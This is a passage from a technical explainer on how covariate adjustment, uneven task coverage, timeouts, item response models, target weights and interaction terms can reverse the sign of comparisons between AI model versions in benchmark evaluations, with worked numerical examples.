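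A larger t-statistic on the covariate makes a reversal possible but not certain. In Knaeble and Dutter's cholesterol regression, the t-statistics are 13.8 for the development index and 3.0 for meat, so by Leamer's rule the coefficient on meat could change sign when the index is dropped, but it is positive with or without the index. Visco found the exact condition for a sign change when one variable is dropped in 1978, and Oksanen restated it with partial correlations in 1987. The sum above is the simplest case of that condition. If other covariates stay in the regression, the partial correlation replaces r.

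A covariate such as domain usually enters as several 0/1 variables, and dropping domain means dropping all of them. Doing so cannot reverse the sign of version's coefficient if the square of version's t-statistic exceeds the F-statistic for the whole group multiplied by the number of variables in it. Evaluators often cluster standard errors by task, because repeated attempts at one task tend to have similar results. This is good practice for judging significance, but Leamer's rule needs the ordinary standard errors. Giles (1989), in *Coefficient sign changes when restricting regression models under instrumental variables estimation*, explains that the rule follows from the algebra of least squares and doesn't rely on statistical assumptions, so it holds even where the ordinary standard errors are wrong as measures of uncertainty.

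Leamer also proposes an *s-value* to summarise how much a result depends on the choice of covariates. It is the average of the two estimates divided by half the distance between them. For 25 and −5, the s-value is 10/15, or 0.67. Any value between −1 and 1 means the two estimates have opposite signs. A lead that shrinks from 25 points to 10 has an s-value of 2.3.

### The geometry

*Sign Hacking with Auxiliary Variable Exploration in the Age of Big Data* (Hu and Yang, 2026) explains reversals geometrically. Each variable is an arrow with one coordinate per run, equal to the variable's value in that run minus its average. The worked example has 400 runs, so its arrows have 400 dimensions, but the angles between them work as they do on paper. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation, so uncorrelated variables are at right angles. Regression finds the multiples of the version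 arrow and the covariate arrow whose sum is closest to the score arrow.

Suppose all three arrows lie in one plane and the angle between version and score is less than 90°, so the raw difference is positive. If the covariate's arrow lies between the other two, any sum of positive multiples of version and covariate points between those two arrows and never reaches the score. The regression can reach it only by overshooting along the covariate and subtracting some of version, so version's coefficient is negative. If the covariate lies on the far side of the score, or on version's side but further from the score than version is, version's coefficient stays positive.

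The score arrow usually sticks out of the plane that contains the other two arrows, and the same reasoning then applies to its shadow on that plane. The worked example is easier to picture if we count easy tasks instead of hard ones, which only reverses the covariate's arrow. The version arrow is 58° from the score's shadow, and the easy-task arrow is 5° from the shadow on the same side, so the covariate lies between them and the sign reverses.

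Knaeble and Dutter describe the full set of covariates that would reverse a given comparison. Drawn as arrows, these covariates fill a double cone centred on the direction halfway between version and score, and the cone gets narrower as the raw correlation rises. Hu and Yang prove that this region has some volume whatever the data, which makes it possible to search deliberately for a covariate that flips the sign.

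### When the regression and the stratum-weighted difference disagree

All of these conditions concern the coefficient in a regression. Another way to adjust is to calculate the difference within each stratum and average the results using target weights. Both methods give −5 in the original worked example, but they can have opposite signs when the gap varies between strata, as in this invented comparison:

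| | New version | Old version | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 760 of 1,000 solved (76%) | 800 of 1,000 solved (80%) | −4 points |
| Hard tasks | 50 of 100 solved (50%) | 760 of 1,900 solved (40%) | +10 points |
| All tasks | 810 of 1,100 solved (73.6%) | 1,560 of 2,900 solved (53.8%) | +19.8 points |

Half of the 4,000 attempts are on easy tasks, so weighting the strata by size gives 0.5 × −4 + 0.5 × 10 = +3 points. The regression with version and difficulty gives −1.8 points because it puts more weight on strata where the two versions have similar numbers of attempts, since those give the most precise comparison. Each stratum's weight is the new version's attempts times the old version's, divided by the total attempts in the stratum. This is 500 for easy tasks and 95 for hard ones, so easy tasks get 84% of the weight.

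The regression coefficient has changed sign, but the stratum-weighted difference has not. Knaeble and Chan note that either reversal can occur without the other, but that both occur in a full paradox, where the difference in every stratum has the opposite sign to the raw difference. For someone whose work is half easy and half hard, +3 is the relevant figure, although it depends heavily on the new version's 100 hard attempts.

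### How often random tables reverse

Knaeble and Chan simulated tables with two versions, two outcomes and two strata. They drew the eight cell probabilities uniformly from all possible sets that add up to 1, the method Pavlides and Perlman used for their figure of one full paradox in sixty tables. *Association and Simpson conversion in 2 × 2 × 2 contingency tables* (2018) credits Hadjicostas with a proof that the probability is exactly 1/60. Knaeble and Chan then asked how well various conditions predict a reversal:

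| Condition | Full paradox if it holds | Full paradox if it fails | Stratum-weighted reversal if it holds | Stratum-weighted reversal if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation condition | 20% | 0% | 75% | 2.3% |
| Odds ratio condition | 15% | 0% | 61% | 1.8% |
| Cornfield's condition | 8% | 0.9% | 35% | 5.1% |

The correlation condition holds exactly when the regression coefficient changes sign, so its row also compares the two kinds of reversal. Of the tables with a reversed coefficient, three quarters also had a reversed stratum-weighted difference, but only a fifth were full paradoxes. Since one random table in sixty is a full paradox, the coefficient reverses in about one in twelve. A coefficient that keeps its sign gives less reassurance about individual strata, because in 46% of those tables the version with the higher average was behind in at least one of the two strata.

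Cornfield's condition requires the covariate to be more strongly associated with both version and score than version is with score, where association is measured by ratios of probabilities. The odds ratio condition is for analysts who can guess an odds ratio but not a correlation. It replaces each correlation on the left of the correlation condition with (√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1), the largest correlation that an odds ratio of OR allows. Knaeble and Chan apply it to a report in which 91 of 1,784 pregnancies with evidence of Zika infection led to a baby with a birth defect, about 5% compared with a usual 3%. They consider whether a lack of folic acid could explain the excess. If a deficiency raises the odds of a defect by a factor of 1.4, the odds of a deficiency would have to be more than five times as high among the infected women for the sign to reverse, which they consider unlikely.

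These percentages depend on how the tables are drawn, so none of them is the frequency of reversals in AI evaluations. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan report a full paradox in 1.66% of uniformly drawn tables, in 2.67% under another standard choice, and in 4.29% under the one they prefer, which produces more tables with some nearly empty cells. The conditional figures also depend on how the tables are drawn. When Knaeble and Chan drew only tables whose totals matched their Zika example, the share of correlation-condition cases with a stratum-weighted reversal fell from 75% to 26%.

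Evaluation logs don't come from any of these distributions, because people decide which version gets which tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that researchers can divide real data along many dimensions, so a small chance of reversal for one covariate is weak evidence about the chance that some covariate in the logs will reverse the comparison.

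## Task difficulty and domain when versions face different tasks

In a fully crossed design, both versions face the same tasks, so adjusting for difficulty or domain can't reverse the sign of the difference between them. Many evaluations start out fully crossed but then lose some runs, which can be enough to change the sign.

### When every version attempts every task

Suppose two versions attempt the same 200 tasks once each. Both versions then face the same share of hard tasks, so the product in the identity from the previous section is the effect of difficulty times zero. Adding difficulty to the regression therefore leaves the coefficient on version equal to the raw difference. The same holds for domain, for difficulty and domain together, for a separate variable for each task, and for task properties that nobody measured, because every product in the identity is zero.

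Some tasks can get more attempts than others, as long as both versions attempt each task equally often. The regression must contain only version and task properties. If it also contains tokens, which differ between the versions, adding difficulty can change the coefficient on version. An interaction term can change it too, because the coefficient then describes the gap on one kind of task.

Adjusting for difficulty is still useful in a fully crossed design because it makes the estimate more precise. Suppose the new version solves 85 of 100 easy tasks and 35 of 100 hard ones, and the old version solves 80 and 30. The difference is 5 percentage points with or without difficulty in the regression, but including it lowers the standard error from 4.9 to 4.3 points because difficulty explains some of the variation in the scores.

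The sign is equally safe in a logistic regression with task effects, although the identity doesn't apply there:

log odds of success = task effect + b × version

Logistic regression picks the values that make the observed results most probable. At those values, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to b is zero. That slope is the new version's actual number of successes minus the number the regression predicts, so the two numbers are equal. The same reasoning applied to the task effects shows that predicted and actual successes are equal on every task, and therefore in total. Since they are equal in total and for the new version, they are also equal for the old version.

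If b is positive, the regression predicts a higher chance of success for the new version on every task. Since both versions attempted the same tasks equally often, the new version's predicted total is higher, and so is its actual total. If b is negative, its actual total is lower. The coefficient and the raw difference therefore always have the same sign. Tasks that both versions always solve or always fail have no finite task effect, but they add the same amount to both totals. The proof also works with difficulty and domain in place of the task effects.

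The size of b is less reliable. Suppose each version attempts each task once, the new version solves 30 tasks that the old one fails, and the old version solves 20 that the new one fails. The regression gives b = 0.81. Conditional logistic regression, which is designed for paired data like these, gives 0.41, exactly half as much before rounding.

This result is closely related to the Rasch model, the simplest model in *item response theory*, which psychologists developed to score exams. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives the formula:

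log odds of success = ability − difficulty

If we multiply the probabilities of a version's results, its ability and its results appear together only in the factor exp(ability × number of tasks solved). So once we know how many tasks a version solved, which ones it solved gives no further information about its ability. Statisticians therefore call the number solved, or raw score, *sufficient*. When all versions attempt the same tasks, ranking them by Rasch ability gives the same order as ranking them by raw score.

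More flexible statistical models can give a different ranking even with complete data. The two-parameter model multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the task's *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the task separates strong AI models from weak ones. The sufficient score is then a weighted total. A version that solves three tasks with a discrimination of 0.5 scores 1.5, while a version that solves only one task with a discrimination of 2 scores 2 and ranks higher. This happens because the statistical model has changed the target weights, not because it has corrected for difficulty, since the tasks were equally hard for both versions. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds interactions between AI models and questions. It notes that when every AI model answers the same questions, the interactions can still affect the ranking,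 but how easy the questions are doesn't.

A fully crossed design balances the tasks but not other differences between versions. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on a common set of benchmarks. A model's contributor accounted for about 9% of the variation relevant to its rank, more than its architecture did. Contributors train and document their models differently, and adjusting for question difficulty can't correct for those differences.

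### How coverage becomes uneven

Adjustment corrects the comparison for missing runs if, among tasks with the same recorded difficulty and domain, a version's missing runs would have gone as well on average as its observed runs. That condition fails when runs are missing because of how they went.

| Source of uneven coverage | Does adjusting for difficulty and domain repair it? |
|---|---|
| Timeouts and dropped runs | No, if failing runs are more likely to be lost. Yes, if the cause was unrelated to the result, such as a server outage |
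| Refusals scored as missing | Usually not, because a version may refuse the tasks it would have failed. The evaluator should decide beforehand how refusals count |
| Subsets chosen for cost | Yes, if recorded task properties determined the choice and both versions ran some tasks of each kind. If both ran the same subset, there is nothing to repair |
| Adaptive testing | Mostly, if the analyst has every result and the task difficulties come from other data |
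| Revised benchmarks | No, if each version ran on a different edition. The old version needs a new run |
| Prompts chosen by users | Partly, because the logs may record domain but seldom difficulty |
| Pooled scores from different benchmarks | Only if enough other models have taken both sets of benchmarks |

Cost is a common reason to run only some of the tasks. *HSPR* (2026) estimates scores on full software-agent benchmarks from 10% of their tasks. Even evaluations that aim for full coverage often leave out a few tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software issues for a model to fix. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its systems, and Anthropic left out 11 when it tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports a score of 74.9% on 477 tasks. On all 500, GPT-5 would have scored 71.5% if it had failed the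 other 23 and 76.1% if it had solved them. A rival that scored 74% on the full benchmark could therefore be ahead of GPT-5 or behind it.

The extremes of that range are unlikely, because the testers dropped tasks that their systems couldn't run, not tasks that the model had failed. Epoch AI calculates that its exclusions could change a score by at most 3.2 points, but leaving out the same tasks lowers GPT-5 Mini's published result only from 59.9% to 59.8%. At least one earlier run had solved 11 of the 16 excluded tasks.

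Adaptive testing can produce a sign reversal without anyone choosing different tasks for the two versions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduces a method that ends an evaluation once its estimates are precise enough, which saves money. But if the rule measures precision in percentage points, it needs more runs where the success rate is near 50% than where it is near 100%. In the following invented example, testing in each domain stops when the 95% confidence interval is 5 points either side of the estimate:

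| | New version | Old version |
|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 97% of 45 runs | 90% of 138 runs |
| Domain B | 50% of 384 runs | 45% of 380 runs |
| All runs | 54.9% | 57.0% |
| Domains weighted equally | 73.5% | 67.5% |

The new version is better in both domains but has the lower raw average. It did so well in domain A that testing there stopped early, so most of its runs are in the harder domain. Weighting the domains equally corrects the comparison. Some adaptive tests also assign harder tasks to a version that is doing well. All versions may then have similar success rates, and the analyst can't compare them without knowing how hard the tasks were.

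Revised benchmarks are harder to deal with. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that models often failed, which found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. If someone corrected those tests and ran only the new model version on the corrected benchmark, the model and the benchmark would change together, and no regression could separate their effects. The test set-up also matters. When Epoch AI upgraded its tools and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it reran the main models and removed older results from its default graph.

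In public arenas, users write a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Both models in a vote answer the same prompt, but across votes one model may have been compared with weaker rivals, or on topics that suited it. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) estimates a separate ranking for each kind of task and accounts for votes being spread unevenly. Its guarantees require every kind of task and every pairing of models to keep appearing as votes accumulate. Without this overlap, the ranking for a rare kind of task depends on the method's assumptions about how similar that kind is to the others.

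### When failed runs go missing

In another invented example, both versions attempt the same 100 easy and 100 hard tasks. The new version is too slow to finish 50 of the hard tasks in time. The test software records no score for these runs, and the analyst's regression leaves them out.

| | New version | Old version | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80 of 100 (80%) | 85 of 100 (85%) | −5 points |
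| Hard tasks, timeouts as failures | 30 of 100 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | −10 points |
| Hard tasks, timeouts as missing | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | +20 points |
| All tasks, timeouts as failures | 110 of 200 (55%) | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | −7.5 points |
| All tasks, timeouts as missing | 110 of 150 (73.3%) | 125 of 200 (62.5%) | +10.8 points |

The new version is 7.5 points behind if timeouts count as failures and 10.8 points ahead if they count as missing. Adjusting for difficulty in the 350 runs left after dropping timeouts reduces the lead to 5 points, but the sign is still wrong. The adjustment accounts for the new version having fewer hard tasks in its average, but not for those tasks being the ones it finished in time, because all hard tasks have the same label.

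Comparing the versions on only the 150 tasks for which both have a score is also unreliable, because the result depends on how many of the other 50 tasks the old version solved. If it solved 10, the new version trails by 3.3 points on the shared tasks, and if it solved 20, the new version leads by 3.3. A regression with a separate effect for each task has the same weakness, because it estimates the difference between two versions from only the shared tasks.

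If the timeouts happened because the new version was slow, and users need an answer within the limit, the timeouts count as failures and the correct difference is −7.5 points. Testers should decide how to count timeouts before the test, when they define the estimand, as Binette and Reiter recommend. If the testers' server crashed, nobody knows how the 50 runs would have ended, so the difference could be anywhere from −7.5 to +17.5 points. The new version is ahead if it would have solved more than 15 of those 50 tasks. Rerunning them is better than any adjustment.

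Refusals raise the same issue. If a new version declines many harmless biology questions, those refusals count as failures in a comparison of the versions as deployed, because users get no answer. Accuracy on the answered questions is a different quantity, and a version can improve it by declining questions it is likely to get wrong.

### Difficulty labels based on the same results

The analyst needs a difficulty label to adjust for uneven coverage. Success rates are the simplest source of one, but using those of the versions being compared is circular. Suppose each version attempts 100 tasks of its own, all equally hard, and the new version solves 70 while the old one solves 50. If the analyst calls a task easy when the version that attempted it solved it, both versions score 100% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones, so the adjusted difference is zero despite the new version's 20-point advantage.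 Basing the label on several models' results weakens this effect but doesn't remove it as long as the tested versions are among them.

In a fully crossed design, circular labels can't change the overall difference, because both versions have the same number of "hard" tasks. But the labels can badly distort the difference within each group. Suppose two identical versions each have a 50% chance of passing any task, and a task is labeled hard if the old version failed it. The old version scores 100% on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones, while the new version scores about 50% on both. The new version therefore seems far better at hard tasks and far worse at easy ones, even though the versions are identical. In Binette and Reiter's example, where Llama 2 led on easy questions and Mistral on hard ones, the labels came from the average performance of a group of language models. If that group was small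 and included either model, circular labeling could explain some of the crossing.

One way to avoid the problem is to measure difficulty by how other models perform on the tasks, as *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* does. These models shouldn't all be closely related to one of the versions being compared, because they would tend to fail the same tasks as that version, and those tasks would then be rated as hard.

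Another option is the time a person needs for the task, which doesn't depend on any model. Vals AI divides SWE-bench Verified into 194 tasks that take a person under 15 minutes, 261 that take 15 minutes to an hour, 42 that take one to four hours and 3 that take longer. But human time no longer predicts much about how the strongest models score on this benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of the tasks that take 15 minutes to an hour and 98% of those that take one to four hours. Adjusting for a label that doesn't predict the score barely changes the coefficient, so an unchanged coefficient wouldn't show that the two versions had equally hard tasks.

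Expert ratings are also independent of the tested versions' scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, with levels from 0 to 5 and above, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions. They prefer this to item response theory, whose difficulty estimates depend on which models and benchmarks the analyst included. Errors in these ratings leave some of the confounding in place.

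### Item response and hierarchical models

Item response models also estimate task difficulty from the results, but they avoid the circularity above by estimating every AI model's ability at the same time. A failure by a strong model then counts as more evidence that a task is hard than a failure by a weak one. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (Kang, 2026) gives an example in which raw averages hide a difference in ability. A system with an ability of 2.0 succeeds on 73% of tasks of difficulty 1.0, and a system with an ability of −0.5 succeeds on 73% of tasks of difficulty −1.5. Only the results of other systems on the same tasks can show that one set was harder.

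The method therefore needs a chain of shared tasks between the versions. Suppose the new version and some other models took only benchmarks A and B, the old version and a different set of models took only C and D, and no model took benchmarks from both groups. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty in the first group leaves the predictions unchanged. So we can't tell from the data which version is better, and any ranking the software reports comes from its default assumptions.

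Kang tested the approach on simulated data, where the true ranking is known. When 12 language models were each tested on all 8 tasks, raw averages and a two-parameter item response model both ranked all 12 correctly. In another simulation, 8 security products were tested against 6 types of attack, with a third of the combinations missing. Raw averages ranked the third-best product first and the second-best fifth, while the item response model recovered the true order.

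Kang then varied how many combinations were missing and how much the tasks differed in difficulty. The correlation between the raw-average ranking and the true one fell as low as 0.24 when the missing combinations depended on difficulty, but no lower than 0.77 when they were random. For the item response model's ranking, the correlation never fell below 0.993. Uneven coverage therefore distorts the raw-average ranking most when it is related to difficulty.

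These results probably overstate how well the item response model works, because Kang fitted it to data generated from the same kind of model. Whether a result was missing also never depended on how the run went, so the simulations don't cover cases like the timeouts above. Kang suggests that raw averages are adequate when coverage exceeds 95% and tasks vary little in difficulty, but this seems too lenient for close comparisons. GPT-5's 477 tasks are 95.4% of SWE-bench Verified, and the missing tasks still left a 4.6-point range of possible results.

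*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar model to real results with far more scores missing. It used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The estimated ranking broadly matched people's experience of using the models, for example by placing GPT-5 above o3. This is weaker evidence than agreement with a known true order, but raw averages would have meant very little because the models had been tested on such different sets of benchmarks.

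This approach could rank two versions in the wrong order for two reasons. First, new benchmarks have few high scores, so Ho and colleagues think their model probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are. That would inflate the estimated ability of a version tested mostly on new benchmarks. Second, the model gives each version a single ability score, which can't show specialisation. It predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If most of a Claude model's known scores were for coding, its overall estimate would be too high.

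Hierarchical models assume that success rates in related domains come from a common distribution, and pull each estimate towards the average of the others. The pull is strongest where there are few runs, so a version that solved 5 of 5 tasks in a domain may get a lower estimate than one that solved 450 of 500. This protects against lucky small samples, but differences in the number of runs can then affect how the versions rank.

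Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework of this kind, *HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute. In their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on about 47% of 1,257 coding items and about 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. The raw average over all items is about 78% because most of them are reasoning items, whereas the hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains. They acknowledge that averaging within each domain first would also reduce the imbalance, but they consider that method unreliable for estimating uncertainty. The two overall figures differ because they use different target weights, and neither is wrong in itself.

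The hierarchical model didn't change the order when Luettgau and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Both it and ordinary t-tests put GPT-4o ahead on DS-1000, a coding benchmark, and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The hierarchical model's intervals on DS-1000 were 47–53% for GPT-4o and 34–40% for Claude, and on BoolQ they were 80–83% and 75–78%. Claude and GPT-4o had answered the same items, so there was no difference in difficulty to correct for.

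Their second dataset is less balanced. It covers four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with 789 to 4,664 runs per model, partly because they tested o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. The hierarchical model included terms for the model, the task and its difficulty. But they analyzed how much reasoning effort helps, and did not report an adjusted ranking to compare with the raw one.

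A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, finds that methods that ignore how the data are grouped give biased estimates and can suggest false differences between models. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues compared a related kind of regression with simpler methods in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, written for NIST, the US standards agency. NIST reports that the two gave similar estimates of accuracy when the regression was well specified, and that the regression estimated uncertainty more efficiently.

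The large changes in ranking occurred in Kang's simulations, while the order in the real comparison on shared items stayed the same. An evaluator with a fully crossed dataset could add evidence from real data by deleting runs to match the pattern of missing runs in their other data, fitting the model to what remains, and checking whether it recovers the order in the complete data.

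## When the advantage differs between tasks

A fully crossed design prevents an uneven mix of tasks from reversing a comparison. But if the new version is better at some kinds of task and worse at others, two analysts can still get opposite signs from the same data. This can happen if they weight the kinds of task differently, if they measure difficulty from different zero points, or if one averages log odds and the other averages percentages.

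### Target weights

Suppose the new version leads by 8 points in coding and 2 in mathematics but trails by 6 in law. With equal weights, its overall advantage is +1.3 points. For a company whose work is 20% coding, 20% mathematics and 60% law, the advantage is −1.6 points. Both figures are correct, but the company should use the second.

The *switching weight* is the share of one kind of task at which the overall advantage changes sign. If coding and mathematics make up equal parts of the remaining work, the new version's average lead outside law is 5 points, and

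overall advantage = 5 × (1 − law share) − 6 × law share

This is zero when the law share is 5/11, so the new version falls behind once law exceeds about 45% of the work. In general, the sign switches when the weight on the tasks where the new version trails equals its lead on the other tasks divided by the sum of that lead and its deficit on the tasks where it trails.

The 45% depends on the rest of the work. The switching weight for law is 57% if the rest is all coding and 25% if it is all mathematics. So the new version is better for any company with less than 25% law, and the old one is better for any company with more than 57%. The 45% is also uncertain because the gaps used to calculate it are estimates. If the confidence interval for the law gap runs from −10 to −2, the 45% could be as low as 33% or as high as 71%, before allowing for error in the other two gaps.

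A benchmark's average has target weights too, even if nobody chose them. Suppose the benchmark contains 100 coding tasks, 100 mathematics tasks and 400 law tasks, and both versions attempt them all:

| What gets equal weight | Weight on law | New minus old |
|---|---|---|
| Each domain | 33% | +1.3 points |
| Neither (domains weighted by the square root of their size) | 50% | −0.5 points |
| Each task | 67% | −2.3 points |

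According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training*, averaging over tasks and averaging over groups produce the same score if all the groups are the same size or if the model scores the same in each group. When two versions of a model attempt the same tasks, both methods give the same gap between the versions as long as that gap is the same in every group.

Weighting each family of similar tasks by the square root of its size is a compromise between counting all tasks equally and counting all families equally. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family with one task. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models on software tasks, uses this weighting for about 230 tasks in 80 families. Dropping it changed METR's results by less than 10%.

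The best source of weights is a record of the user's own work. If there is no such record, Binette and Reiter suggest methods from decision analysis, such as asking people which of two criteria matters more and turning their answers into weights. They regard any choice of weights as subjective.

### How often real models trade places

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* tested 15 open-weight models on 32,954 English questions. It is the source of the earlier finding that 29.5% of model pairs, or 31 of 105, swap places between science questions and art and sports questions. Some of these pairs were probably near ties that chance could have reversed.

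Errors in the subject labels are a less likely explanation. A language model assigned the labels, with 87.1% accuracy on a validation set. When the researchers deliberately corrupted 30% of the labels, the share of reversed pairs fell to 15.6% with random errors and 18.8% with errors like the labelling model's own. Mislabelling makes the subjects more alike, so it probably hides more reversals than it creates.

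Popular evaluations differ enough in their mix of subjects that the choice of evaluation can change which version is ahead. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on models' answers, but more than half of those in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A version that trailed by 6 points in these subjects and led by 5 in the others would have a switching weight of 45%, so it would be ahead with Chatbot Arena's mix and behind with MMLU's.

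*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* also drew 1,000-question tests with four different mixes of subjects, repeating this 100 times. On average, a model's mean accuracy varied by 3.39 points between mixes. Changing the mix had a statistically significant effect on a model's rank in 53.3% of the comparisons, though with 100 repetitions even a small shift can be significant. Qwen3-30B ranked first on a test built for a legal chatbot, while Qwen3-Next-80B ranked first on a general test balanced by subject.

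Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, studied 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and removed questions from overrepresented topics. Accuracy often changed significantly on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions on which performance varied by topic, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, where performance was more even across topics. These are changes in individual models' scores, and two models can both gain or lose several points without changing rank.

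Which model does better can also depend on question difficulty, as in Binette and Reiter's comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral. They divided the benchmark's 494 questions into three equal groups by difficulty and left out the hardest because open models did so badly on it. Across the remaining easy and hard groups, Mistral led by half a point, but Llama 2 was 8 points ahead on the easy questions and 9 points behind on the hard ones. With about 165 questions per group, these differences have standard errors of roughly 4 and 5 points if we treat the models' results as independent, so the reversal is plausible but not certain.

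### Interactions and centring

A regression can let the advantage vary with difficulty by including the product of version and difficulty:

score = a + b × version + c × difficulty + e × version × difficulty

The new version's advantage at difficulty d is now b + e × d. Suppose difficulty runs from 1 to 5, both versions attempt equally many tasks at each level, and the fitted advantage is −4 + 3d. The coefficient on version is −4, which is the advantage at difficulty zero, a level that none of the tasks have.

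Analysts often *centre* a covariate by subtracting its average, here 3. The formula for the advantage then becomes 5 + 3 × (d − 3), and the coefficient on version becomes +5, which is the advantage on tasks of average difficulty. The regression predicts the same score for every run with or without centring. In these data, +5 also equals the raw difference, because both versions attempted the same tasks and the advantage follows a straight line.

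An analyst who adds the product without centring would therefore see a raw difference of +5 and a seemingly adjusted difference of −4. The −4 is the difference on tasks of difficulty zero and is not adjusted for anything, so the change of sign is not a real reversal. Its significance test likewise tests only whether the versions differ at difficulty zero.

The average to subtract is the average difficulty of the tasks the user cares about, which may differ from the average in the data. If a company's tasks have an average difficulty of 1.2, the new version's expected advantage on them is −4 + 3 × 1.2 = −0.4 points. Two teams that each subtract the average from their own data can report different coefficients for the same pair of versions just because one team tested harder tasks.

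The same issue arises with domains. If the regression allows the advantage to vary by domain, software usually treats one domain as the reference, and the coefficient on version is the advantage in that domain. In the earlier example, the coefficient would be +8 with coding as the reference and −6 with law. Many programs use the alphabetically first domain as the reference, so renaming a domain could change the coefficient's sign.

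### Reporting the whole range

An analyst can report the advantage at each level of difficulty instead of a single coefficient. Suppose that after centring, the coefficient on version has a standard error of 1.4 and the coefficient on the product has a standard error of 1.0. In this balanced design the two estimates are uncorrelated, so the standard error of the advantage at difficulty d is √(1.4² + (d − 3)² × 1.0²). When the estimates are correlated, the formula also needs a term for their covariance.

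| Difficulty | Advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −5.8 to 3.8 |
| 2 | +2 | −1.4 to 5.4 |
| 3 | +5 | 2.3 to 7.7 |
| 4 | +8 | 4.6 to 11.4 |
| 5 | +11 | 6.2 to 15.8 |

The new version is clearly ahead from level 3 upwards. The data don't show which version is better at level 1, although the fitted line is negative there.

A straight line can also miss a large interaction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Each copy practised on mathematics problems from one of five difficulty levels, and the researchers then tested it on all five. These are the results for two of the copies:

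| Test level | Trained on level 5 | Trained on level 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 93.5% | +1.0 |
| 2 | 91.0% | 88.5% | +2.5 |
| 3 | 78.0% | 81.0% | −3.0 |
| 4 | 73.0% | 80.0% | −7.0 |
| 5 | 64.0% | 57.0% | +7.0 |
| Average | 80.1% | 80.0% | +0.1 |

A straight line fitted to the five differences runs only from −0.4 to +0.6, so a regression that treats difficulty as a single number would suggest that the two copies are equally good at every level. Using a separate variable for each level would show the 7-point gaps.

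Those gaps partly reflect practice, since each copy was tested on the same problems it had trained on. Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with separate test problems, and the pattern reversed: the copy trained on level 5 was 2.5 points ahead on level 4 and 2.5 behind on level 5. But every score in that test is a multiple of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 problems per level, so each gap would be a single problem.

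In another of their experiments, the covariate is how similar the test problems are to the training problems. The 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 2,000 similar problems. Its gain over the original model fell from +7.25 points on the most similar test problems to −2.50 on the least similar, and averaged +3.5 when the five groups of test problems were weighted equally. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain fell from +2.25 to −3.75, and the equally weighted average was −0.25. Each group had only 80 problems, so a loss of 2.5 points is a difference of two problems, and the steady decline is more convincing than the change of sign.

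METR's main measure also allows the advantage to vary with difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined in the same way. Each model's curve has its own slope, so two curves can cross. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon METR had published, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, compared with 32 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR has since corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. The uncertainty was large even without that error, with a 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon that ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

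Each curve has only two parameters, so results on one kind of task affect the estimate for another. METR (2026) notes that doing better on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. In a later test of its modelling choices, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. A new version with the altered results would have done at least as well as the original on every task and still had a shorter 50% horizon.

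METR also tried a single slope for all models. The curves then can't cross, so the models rank in the same order at 50% and 80% success. If every model attempted the same tasks, weighted the same way, their weighted average scores also follow this order, by the proof for fully crossed designs. The single slope predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative METR tried, which suggests that METR's data were too limited to estimate a separate slope for each model reliably.

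### Percentage points and log odds

The sign can also depend on the scale. In this invented example, both versions attempt the same 100 easy and 100 hard tasks:

| | New version | Old version | Difference in points | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
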